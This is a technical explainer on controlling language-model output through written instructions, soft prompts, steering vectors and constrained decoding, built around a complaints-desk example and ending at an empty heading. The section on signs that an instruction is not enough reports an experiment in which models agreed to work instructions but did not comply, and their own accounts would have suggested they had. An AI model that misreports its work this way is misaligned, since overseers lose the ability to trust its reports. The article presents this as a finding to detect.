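# Soft prompts, grammars and steering vectors: controlling a language model's output without written instructions

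## Where a language model's output can be controlled

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and the software around it picks a token and adds it to the text. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Engineers call a model frozen when its weights stay unchanged while someone trains or applies a control.

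People usually control a language model with written instructions, such as a sentence typed before a question or a system prompt, which an operator places ahead of every conversation. Three other methods also leave the model's weights unchanged. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors (lists of numbers) placed before the input instead of words. A steering vector is a direction that software adds to the model's internal state while the model runs. A grammar is a formal set of rules that defines which strings are valid output. Constrained decoding enforces these rules by giving zero probability to every token that would break them.

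A company that sells household appliances might use a model to handle customer complaints. For each message, the model must return a category from a fixed list (billing, delivery, fault, conduct, other) and an "urgent" flag, true or false, then write a short reply in a formal tone. A routing program reads the category and the flag, while the customer reads only the reply. The company could use any of the four controls for this task, and they would act at different points in the computation.

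### The path of a token

Suppose a customer writes that a new washing machine is leaking. A tokeniser splits the message into tokens, and the model looks up each one in a table that has a row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next steps in the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

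Each token position now carries a running vector, which starts as the embedding and passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, in two steps:

- vector after attention = vector + attention output
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The vectors the model computes inside its layers are its activations.

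The feed-forward step works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, attention assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds up the information from them in proportion to the weights. This lets the word "leaking" influence a category the model produces forty tokens later. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two vectors per position and layer, a key (which determines how much weight the position gets) and a value (the content it passes on). These stored vectors are the model's attention memory of the conversation, usually called the key-value cache.

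For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Only the last position counts for the next token, because it alone has access to the whole input. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

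p(w) = exp(z(w)) / sum of exp(z(v)) over all tokens v.

Suppose the complaints model has reached the point where the category should go, and only three tokens are possible: "Sorry" with a logit of 3, "delivery" with 2 and "fault" with 1. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Sampling draws one token at random with those probabilities, so about two times in three the model would begin an apology where the routing program needs a category.

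### Four places to intervene

A written instruction acts at the start, on the text. It becomes tokens, embeddings and entries in the attention memory just as the complaint does, and the model treats the two differently only because of its training.

A soft prompt enters one step later, as trained vectors that need not match the embedding of any real word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes it as a small matrix stacked on top of the embedded input. If the input has n rows and the soft prompt has p, the frozen model processes all n + p rows in the same way. Prefix tuning, a variant introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), puts trained vectors directly into the attention memory of every layer. These vectors stay fixed when later tokens attend to them, whereas a soft prompt at the input acts only through what the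 layers compute from it.

Steering vectors act on a model's activations, most often in the residual stream. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) describes the operation as replacing the state h with h + α·w, where w is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The vector changes the state at positions that already hold text, whereas a prefix takes up positions of its own. Later layers then compute from the changed state.

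*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests the choice of layer matters a good deal. For each of 256 sentences, the researchers searched for a single vector that would make a small frozen GPT-2 model reproduce the sentence word for word. On an overlap score with a maximum of 100, vectors added at every step scored 100 in the sixth or seventh layer, 34 at the embeddings and 7 at the output head. The low score at the head is expected because no layer remains to process the vector, and it pushes the logits the same way at every step. Reproducing a sentence is a different task from making a reply more formal, so these results are weak evidence about which layer would suit the complaints desk.

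A grammar acts last, on the logits. In the example above, the rules allow "delivery" and "fault" and forbid "Sorry". The decoder removes "Sorry" and rescales the rest, which gives "delivery" 73 per cent and "fault" 27 per cent. This guarantees that the output is a permitted category, but it does not help the model choose the right one, because the odds between the two words do not change.

Only this last control can rule anything out. The exponential in softmax is always greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability, however an instruction, a soft prompt or a steering vector changes the logits. Software that always takes the top-scoring token removes chance, but which token scores highest still varies with the complaint. This is one way to understand the remark in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) that prompting has a fundamental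 limit with hard constraints.

Other classifications are similar but divide the methods differently. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM Research, distinguishes controls on the input, on the model's internal state and on the output, plus a "structural" group that changes the weights or the architecture. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, divides methods that work at run time into prompting, manipulation of the latent space (the model's internal vectors) and decoding algorithms. Soft prompts fit such schemes badly because they enter the model like a prompt but are produced by training. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes them as parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the methods that adapt a model by training a small set of numbers.

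### What each control needs and what it leaves behind

| Control | Where it acts | Access it needs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Text | A text interface | A paragraph of prose |
| Soft prompt | Embeddings, or the attention memory of every layer | Gradients for training, then a way to feed in vectors | A table of numbers |
| Steering vector | Activations | Software that can read and change activations during a run | A list of numbers, with a layer and a strength |
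| Grammar | Logits | Control of the decoding step, or a provider's schema option | A rule file |

Gradients measure how a small change in each trained number would alter the probability of the desired output. Computing them means working backwards through the whole model, which in practice requires the weights. To change activations, a developer inserts hooks, pieces of code that run in the middle of the model's computation. A company that pays to use another company's model over the internet usually has access to neither gradients nor hooks. It can enter text and often supply a schema, a description of the output format that the provider enforces.

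The schema option may also add text to the prompt. According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Structured outputs*, the service compiles the schema into a grammar, which constrains the logits, and also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format.

Soft prompts and steering vectors are small compared with the models they control. Lester and colleagues report that a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, for a model with 11 billion weights. A steering vector for a model with a residual stream 4,096 wide has 4,096 numbers, but applying it also requires other settings. In an example from Miehling and colleagues, which reduces a chat model's tendency to agree with the user, these settings include the layer (15), the multiplier (−10) and the token positions to change.

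The numbers in a vector also have meaning only within the model they came from. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream and adjusting the matrices that use it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A vector that stands for formality in one model may therefore be noise in another that behaves identically. A paragraph of instructions or a rule file keeps its meaning when the model changes, though its effect may differ.

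Differences in memory and computation seldom determine which method to use. An instruction takes up attention memory on every request and a steering vector does not, but Wu calculates that even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1 per cent to the computation once the text reaches a few thousand tokens.

### Origins

OpenAI's GPT-3 made written instructions a normal way to use a frozen model in 2020, and prefix tuning and soft prompts followed in 2021. Constrained decoding is older. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* traces it from work by Hokamp and Liu in 2017 and Post and Vilar in 2018 to Outlines, a 2023 software library that compiles formats into decoding rules. OpenAI introduced its schema option in August 2024. According to an OpenAI staff member quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the service first converts each schema into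 a grammar. Subramani and co-authors steered an older type of network with added vectors in 2019, and coined the term "steering vector" in their 2022 work on transformers.

### Form and degree

The complaints desk has two kinds of requirement, and the first concerns form. Each record must have one of five categories and a flag that is true or false, so there are exactly ten valid records. A few lines of code can check whether an output is one of them, and a grammar can express the requirement completely. Provider schemas can too, with small exceptions. Anthropic warns that a refusal, or a response that hits its length limit, may not match the schema.

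OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the guide to the company's schema option, cautions that output in the right format can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent content to fill the schema when the input is unrelated to it. A record that files a leaking washing machine under "billing" still fits the schema, as does one that lists an advertisement sent to the complaints address by accident as an urgent fault.

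No such list exists for formality. "We regret the inconvenience" is more formal than "Sorry about that", but many replies fall between them, and reasonable readers will disagree about where acceptable replies begin. A grammar could forbid exclamation marks and contractions, but it would still allow chatty or brusque replies. The desk needs to push the model towards formality by the right amount.

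*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) observes that an instruction such as "act like a child" underspecifies the desired behaviour, so its writer cannot set precisely how far the model should move from its usual manner. Steering strength can be set precisely because it is a number, but raising it by equal steps doesn't necessarily change the output by equal amounts. In one of Subramani's examples, steering the sentence "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment changed nothing at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty".

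### Three questions for any control

A control should be judged by its target effect, meaning how much it changes the behaviour it is meant to change, and by its side effects, meaning whatever else it changes. A steering vector that makes replies formal but also vague about refunds has a good target effect and may still be useless to a customer service desk. Increasing a control's strength can also worsen both. Miehling and colleagues tested a related method, which increases a small model's attention to its instructions so that it follows them better, at strengths from 5 to 30. Beyond roughly 10 to 15, the quality of the responses fell further and the model also followed its instructions less well.

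To describe whether a control keeps working when conditions change, Ostermann and colleagues separate reliability, which is stable behaviour under repeated trials and varied inputs, from generalisation, which is whether an adjustment carries over to settings absent from training. At the complaints desk, a customer might write in Portuguese or include the sentence "mark this as urgent", or the provider might replace the model with a newer version. A control tuned on last year's English messages may have an excellent record but never have been tested under any of these changes.

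Auditability is how far a reviewer can establish what a control does from the control itself, tests and records. Tests alone will not reveal which control is at work. Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that adjusting one model's logits can reproduce any next-token probabilities an outsider might observe from a different, unadjusted model, provided the first model gives some probability to every token involved. The proof covers only logits. Camargo extends the conclusion to hidden instructions and steering vectors by analogy, which seems reasonable but is a weaker claim. A reviewer who sees only the complaints desk's replies could therefore find that they lean formal but be unable to tell whether a paragraph of instructions, a vector or the model's own training is responsible. To find out, the reviewer needs the artefact and a record showing that the server loaded it.

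## Writing an instruction and measuring how well it is followed

A written instruction takes minutes to draft, anyone at the complaints desk can read it, and it works through any provider's text interface. A steering vector or a trained adapter needs extra files and engineering work. This is partly why *On representation steering* advises developers to start with prompting, as a baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat.

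Comparing other methods with a carelessly written instruction makes them look better than they are. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of instruction for making Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, bring a given concept into its answers. One was a fixed sentence with the concept's name filled in, and the other was an instruction that a larger model tailored to each concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the fixed sentence raised expression of the concept by 0.77 and lowered the answers' relevance to the question by 0.30. The tailored instructions raised expression by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

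### A procedure for the baseline

The complaints desk could build its baseline in five steps:

1. State the behaviour so that two people would usually agree on whether a reply shows it. "Formal" might mean no contractions, no exclamation marks, and the customer's title and surname in the greeting.
2. Write several wordings, including at least one that someone has worked on seriously.
3. Fix a test set of real messages before looking at any output, and include awkward cases such as advertisements and one-line complaints.
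4. Score every wording on the same messages, along with a run that has no instruction at all, to show what the model does unprompted.
5. Keep a second set of messages aside, and use it once, on the winning wording.

The last step corrects for luck. Suppose six wordings all have a true success rate of 80 per cent and the desk tries each on 100 messages. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85 per cent by chance alone. The held-out set gives a fairer figure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own results are similarly optimistic, because they chose each method's strength on the same prompts they used to evaluate it.

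The desk will have to repeat the exercise if it changes models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the best prompt template was the same across models on only about 30 per cent of datasets.

### Three scores and their harmonic mean

Code can score the category and the flag, but tone needs a reader. Steering benchmarks usually give that job to a second language model, called a judge. Yang and colleagues follow an earlier benchmark, AxBench, in which the judge gives each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2:

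- expression: whether the response shows the target behaviour (0 for absent, 1 for faint, 2 for clear)
- relevance: whether it relates to the user's request (0 for unrelated, 1 for indirectly related, 2 for directly related)
- fluency: whether it reads naturally (0 for incomprehensible or repetitive, 1 for noticeable errors, 2 for almost perfect)

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/expression + 1/relevance + 1/fluency), or 0 if any of the three is 0.

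A formal reply that addresses the complaint in awkward English scores 2, 2 and 1, so its overall score is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. A single zero makes the overall score 0, so a formal, fluent reply about the wrong subject scores 0 overall, even though its ordinary average is 1.33.

The order of calculation also matters, so Yang and colleagues calculate each reply's overall score before averaging across replies. Suppose one reply scores 2, 2, 0 and another scores 0, 2, 2. Both have an overall score of 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each of the three scores across the replies first would give 1, 2, 1, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

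The relevance judge scores only whether a reply is on topic, so a courteous reply that promises a refund the company doesn't offer can still get a 2. The expression scale stops at "clear", so an absurdly stiff letter can score as well as a normal business letter. The desk would need separate checks for both problems.

### What a judge can get wrong

AxBench compared its judge with five people, who each rated 30 responses. The judge's ratings correlated with the people's at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge was about as good as another human rater, but this agreement is only moderate, so detecting a small difference between two wordings of an instruction requires a large test set.

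The measured rate of compliance can depend on which model judges the outputs. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) measured how often models broke a constraint that they could evidently recall. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 7.9 per cent when a Claude Opus model was the judge and 42.1 per cent when GPT-5.4 judged itself. Anyone comparing wordings of an instruction should use the same judge throughout and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

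Programs that check models' responses also make mistakes. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) audited their checking programs, and the corrections reversed 8 per cent of the verdicts.

### Sensitivity to wording and layout

Sclar and colleagues found in 2024 that changing spacing, separators and capitals could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026). *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports a 30-point shift from changing only the separator between examples.

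Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, conventional automatic scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy between 25 and 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a judge that accepted any phrasing of the right answer, the standard deviation was 0.005. But when people marked a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, only 73 per cent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change between right and wrong. The routing program at the complaints desk is also a rigid scorer, and it counts a correct category in an unexpected form as an error.

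Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used code to check explicit requirements such as "at least 400 words". They expanded each of 541 prompts into a group of ten by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail. GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original prompts, but passed all ten in only 78.4 per cent of groups. Passing all ten is harder than passing one, and if every prompt had a 95.9 per cent chance of passing and failures were independent, GPT-5 would pass all ten in only 66 per cent of groups. Its failures must therefore cluster in certain groups. Rephrasing alone lowered the pass rate less, with GPT-5 passing the original and three rewordings in 90.4 per cent of cases.

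Tests of newer models give mixed results on whether wording matters. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' decisions across 262 paraphrased questions. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent an alien creature. Across six wordings of that request, the mean novelty score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Each reworded prompt had only ten responses per model, and one rewording added that the creature had "evolved", so wording alone may have less effect than these ranges suggest. Still, wording probably matters more for an open-ended request than for a choice between fixed options, and the desk's replies are closer to the open-ended kind.

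Running the same prompt many times won't reveal whether the output is sensitive to small changes in wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that selected nearly the same genes each time they received a prompt, but different ones when the wording changed slightly.

Small errors in writing an instruction can seriously affect a model's output. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a mathematics test whose instruction showed the answer format with the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 43.8 per cent of its outputs.

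There is some evidence about which instructions give more consistent results. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 12,000 instructions in 11 variants each through one model and used another model as judge. Instructions with high and stable scores tended to contain specialist terms and explicit actions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs". Rewriting prompts this way cut the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7 per cent. Some of the variants added vagueness or irrelevant background, so the study measures more than the effect of synonyms.

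No layout is best in general. Eliav gave five models the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose and a table, and found no reliable advantage for markdown. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a serious problem with particular layouts. With 40 rules, it followed 18 percentage points fewer of them in prose than in plain text, and its output often contained fragments of rule-checking where the essay should have been.

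### Several instructions at once

The desk's system prompt might have a dozen rules about greetings, length, refunds and tone. If the model follows each rule with probability p and failures are independent, it follows all k rules with probability p^k. A model that follows each of eight rules 95 per cent of the time will follow all eight in 66 per cent of replies.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with code. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 41 per cent of the individual constraints, but only 5.7 per cent of responses satisfied all eight. The share of responses that met every constraint fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12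 of the 15 models. Within each model, failing one constraint was nearly independent of failing another. Planning before writing did not help, while self-correction or five attempts moved the 50 per cent threshold by only one or two constraints.

These constraints were unusually hard. Most of Eliav's rules only require or forbid a particular word, and models could handle more of them. The table gives the share of responses that satisfied every rule:

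| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Rules can also conflict. Anand and Chattaraj combined up to 20 instructions at random and measured the share that each model followed. The share was about 96 per cent with one instruction, but with twenty it fell to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Some combinations were impossible to satisfy. An instruction to output JSON, a common data format, was incompatible with nine others, and in one response GPT-5-mini broke four of its seven other instructions by obeying it. Vasileva screened out impossible combinations, which may explain why the two studies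 disagree about interference. At the complaints desk, "output only JSON" conflicts with "begin with a greeting" unless the prompt makes clear that the letter belongs inside a field of the record.

Anand and Chattaraj also had a model rewrite the instructions as an ordered checklist with notes on which rule takes priority. This raised compliance by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100 per cent. Reasoning before answering seems to help less. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,094 violations on business document tasks with reasoning mode on and 1,202 with it off.

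### Compliance with system prompts

Operators put standing rules in the system prompt because they expect those rules to override a user's message. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models often overlooked relevant rules or failed to resolve conflicts between the operator and the user. Later models do better, though unevenly. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests such conflicts, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.2 and GPT-5 Mini, at low reasoning effort, scored 86.4. A small model chosen to save money may not match the best published results.

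A model may follow a list of rules better in the user's message than in the system prompt, even when the two don't conflict. When Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message, compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and did not clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Signs that an instruction is not enough

Format errors can be rare in testing and still cause trouble at high volume. Vasileva asked 15 models to put their answers between two tags. Twelve did so at least 90 per cent of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported 93 per cent on its own schema test without constrained decoding. Even at 99.5 per cent, a desk with 10,000 messages a day would have 50 records a day that the routing program couldn't read. A modest test set can't rule out such errors. If 1 per cent of outputs are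 faulty, 300 test messages will still all pass about one time in twenty.

Another sign is that the desk can't find the right degree of a behaviour. It can try "formal", "fairly formal" and "slightly formal", but each wording has its own side effects. If one produces chatty replies and the next stiff ones, a steering vector may be worth testing.

A model sometimes agrees to an instruction and then doesn't follow it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models worked on 50 files under instructions about how to do the work, such as reading each file individually. In the default condition, the models agreed to the instructions in at least 90 per cent of the 60 sessions and complied in none. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed ten times out of ten. Detecting this failure requires checking the record of the files a model opened, because its own account of the work would have indicated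 that it complied.

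## Training a soft prompt

To improve a written instruction, someone has to reword it and test it again. A soft prompt consists of numbers, so training can improve it in small steps from examples. For this training, the complaints desk needs labelled data and a model whose weights it can load.

### The procedure

Suppose the desk has 500 past messages with their correct categories, and a model with 8 billion weights whose embeddings are 4,096 numbers wide. Training then goes as follows:

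1. Choose the number of vectors, for instance 20.
2. Give them starting values, either at random or by copying the embeddings of a written instruction.
3. Place them before the embeddings of a message and run the frozen model.
4. Compute the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct category a low probability.
5. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in the 20 vectors affected the loss, and adjust only those numbers.
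6. Repeat with the other messages, and stop when the loss on a held-out set no longer falls.

If P stands for the soft prompt, x for a message and y for the correct output, training looks for the P that minimises

loss(P) = − sum over examples, and over the tokens t of y, of log p(y(t) | P, x, earlier tokens of y).

If the correct token is "delivery" and the model assigns it a probability of 24 per cent, that token adds 1.43 to the loss. At 90 per cent, it adds 0.11.

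A soft prompt of twenty vectors of width 4,096 contains 81,920 numbers, equal to 0.001 per cent of the number of weights in the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 164 KB, so one server can keep a separate soft prompt for every department and, as Li and Liang point out, process requests with different prefixes in the same batch. The numbers work only with the model they were trained with, and people can't read them as they would an instruction.

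Freezing the weights saves more memory than time, because every training step still runs forwards and backwards through the whole model. In Li and Liang's experiments, one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix training and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained 20-vector soft prompts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of their classification tasks had 400 training sentences and five closely related labels, such as "designer", "author" and "inventor". Average accuracy on new sentences was 74 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Training took at most about 260 updates per task, compared with the 30,000 used by Lester and colleagues.

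### Choosing the settings

Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector, but using more than 20 added little. Using more than 100 slightly worsened the larger models' performance. The best length also depends on the task. Li and Liang got their best results with prefixes of 10 positions for describing tables in words and 200 for summarising news articles. Longer prefixes fitted the training examples better but did slightly worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting.

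A soft prompt's starting values matter most when the model is small or there are few training examples. Lester and colleagues compared starting from random numbers, embeddings of common words and embeddings of the class names. Class names worked best in small models, but the choice made no difference in a model with 11 billion weights. Li and Liang found that, with small training sets, random starting values gave poor and erratic results. Starting from real words helped even when the words were irrelevant to the task, such as "elephant", and relevant words did slightly better.

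The desk's best written instruction is therefore a sensible starting point. Its embeddings already form a valid soft prompt, so training starts at the instruction's level of performance. The desk can then use the held-out messages to check whether training improves on it.

Published learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, are a poor guide. Lester and colleagues used 0.3, which is 6,000 times the 0.00005 used by Li and Liang. In more recent work, Kongsomjit and colleagues used 0.0001 for one group of tasks and 0.001 for another, and *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) used 0.0005. These studies also differ in their update rules and in what they train, so the desk should try several rates on its own held-out data.

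It should also repeat the training with different random seeds and different samples of examples. For each small training set size, Li and Liang drew five samples and trained with two seeds on each. Results can be consistent across seeds even when the method fails. Lester and colleagues found that some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks, with little variation over three runs, because they never produced a valid class label. The models copied pieces of the input or returned nothing. They had originally been trained to fill gaps marked with special tokens, and the soft prompt could not override that training. Even with a soft prompt, the routing program would still need a grammar to restrict the output to valid labels.

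In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest also monitoring the geometry of the vectors. They treated each vector as a point and measured the distances at which the points join into clusters. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average distance had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy. This may be only because both increase during training, and accuracy on held-out examples is easier to measure.

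### Vectors at every layer

Prefix tuning trains key and value vectors for the attention in every layer. In a model with 32 layers whose keys and values are each 4,096 wide, a prefix of 20 positions has 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 = 5.2 million numbers. That is 64 times as many as a soft prompt of the same length. Many current models have narrower keys and values, which reduces the total.

Li and Liang found that adjusting all these numbers directly made training unstable, so they trained a smaller table and a feed-forward network that expanded it into the full prefix. After training, they discarded the network and kept only the prefix. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, attribute much of the benefit of training the prefix this way to the structure it creates between keys and values, which lets the prefix learn from fewer examples.

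The extra layers made a large difference in GPT-2, the small model that Li and Liang used for describing tables. Their prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts on a scale up to 100, while training vectors only at the input scored at most 62.2. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2. With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 points. It did slightly worse than full fine-tuning at summarising, where the articles were long and training examples plentiful.

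In a different experiment on GPT-2, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) also got better results from the inner layers. Their sentence-recovery test, reported in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, scored 34 at the embeddings and 100 in the middle layers. They added a vector to the existing embeddings instead of placing new ones in front, so the test did not directly measure a soft prompt's capacity. In the sixth layer, adding the vector at the first step alone scored 99.8. The result also depended little on the random start, since all eight starts recovered the sentence perfectly for 63 of 64 book sentences.

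Lester and colleagues showed that training vectors only at the input can be enough in a larger model. They tested versions of T5, a Google model, on eight language-understanding tasks. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning in the smaller versions but matched it at 11 billion weights. A soft prompt on one of the smaller versions also outperformed GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger, but the soft prompt was trained on a full labelled dataset, while GPT-3 was given only a few written examples. *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a 2023 survey, likewise reports that soft prompts become comparable to full fine-tuning at about 10 billion weights. The models in these comparisons date from 2020 or earlier, and a model's size alone no longer indicates much about its ability.

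### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, identified a limit on what any prefix can do within one attention layer. Attention first computes a score s(i, j) for how relevant position j is to position i, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / sum over r of exp(s(i, r)).

Now put one trained vector in front, at position 0. The scores between the original positions stay the same, and the denominator gains one term:

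A′(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 0)) + sum over r of exp(s(i, r))).

Write a(i) for the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix. The other positions divide what remains in their old proportions:

A′(i, j) = (1 − a(i)) · A(i, j).

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.6 to "leaking", 0.3 to "machine" and 0.1 to "yesterday" when the model chooses a category. If a prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. "Leaking" still gets twice as much as "machine", and no prefix can reverse their order in this layer.

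The layer's output is the average of the values at all positions, using these weights. If t(i) is the old output and v is the prefix's value, the new output is

t′(i) = a(i) · v + (1 − a(i)) · t(i).

A prefix with one vector mixes a fixed vector into the output, and the message affects only how strongly. With several prefix vectors, the mixture could vary more between messages, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way regardless of the input.

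The derivation assumes that the original positions enter the layer unchanged, which is true only of the first layer. Later layers receive activations that the prefix has already altered, so their attention patterns can change. Petrov and colleagues show that these indirect changes are still more restricted than those possible by retraining the weights. The same limit applies to written instructions, which also add positions before the message without changing the weights.

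### Which tasks a prefix can teach

Petrov and colleagues trained a very small transformer to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time, then tried to make it sort in descending order. Accuracy on the new task was 85 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0 per cent with a one-vector prefix. The model had learned to look for the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

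They trained another model on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. With nothing to indicate the task, the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make it do any one of them, with accuracies from 90 to 98 per cent.

A deeper model, trained on the same four tasks, was then tested on two new ones. With a ten-vector prefix, it was 93 per cent accurate at sorting digits and adding one to each, which combined two skills it already had. It was only 1 per cent accurate at replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurred. A transformer needs only two layers to do this kind of counting, but none of the original tasks had required it.

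A large language model has far more skills that a prefix can draw out. Sorting complaints into five familiar categories and writing formally are probably among them. A prefix would be less likely to work for a company code that depends on an unusual comparison between distant parts of a message. The desk can test this by checking whether training accuracy stays low even with a longer prompt and several learning rates.

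### Objections to the limit

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) accepts that prefix tuning often performs badly but disputes this explanation. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but results remained poor. This need not contradict the derivation, which covers a single layer with fixed inputs. The paper instead attributes the poor results to a trade-off between the prefix and the input. If every position had the same attention score, 20 prefix vectors would receive 20 per cent of the attention when placed before an 80-token complaint, but only 1 per cent before one of 1,980 tokens. A longer prefix would have more influence but leave less attention for the complaint.

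In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that, in the right network, a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prefix vector stores a location and a value. The head compares the input with every location and averages the values, giving most weight to those at the nearest locations. With enough locations, this average can approximate any such function.

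The proof requires specially constructed weights, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The prefix may also need to be enormous. In the smallest case the theorem covers, the prefix length that guarantees an error below ε grows as (1/ε)^378, although Petrov and colleagues note that a better proof might reduce this.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved that suitable soft prompts can make even a one-layer attention network with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. They calculated the prompts by solving linear equations. Using random weights requires a longer prompt, larger numbers in the prompt and a wider network. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right written prompt.

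These theorems show that suitable prompts exist, but the desk has to find one for a particular model from 500 examples. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit closer to that situation. It treats a trained model as a predictor that infers from its input which kind of task from its training it is facing. A prompt supplies evidence about the task, so it works well when the target resembles a task from training. Some other targets require changes to the weights. The experiments, like those of Petrov and colleagues in 2023, used small networks built for the purpose.

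### Prefixes that replace long documents

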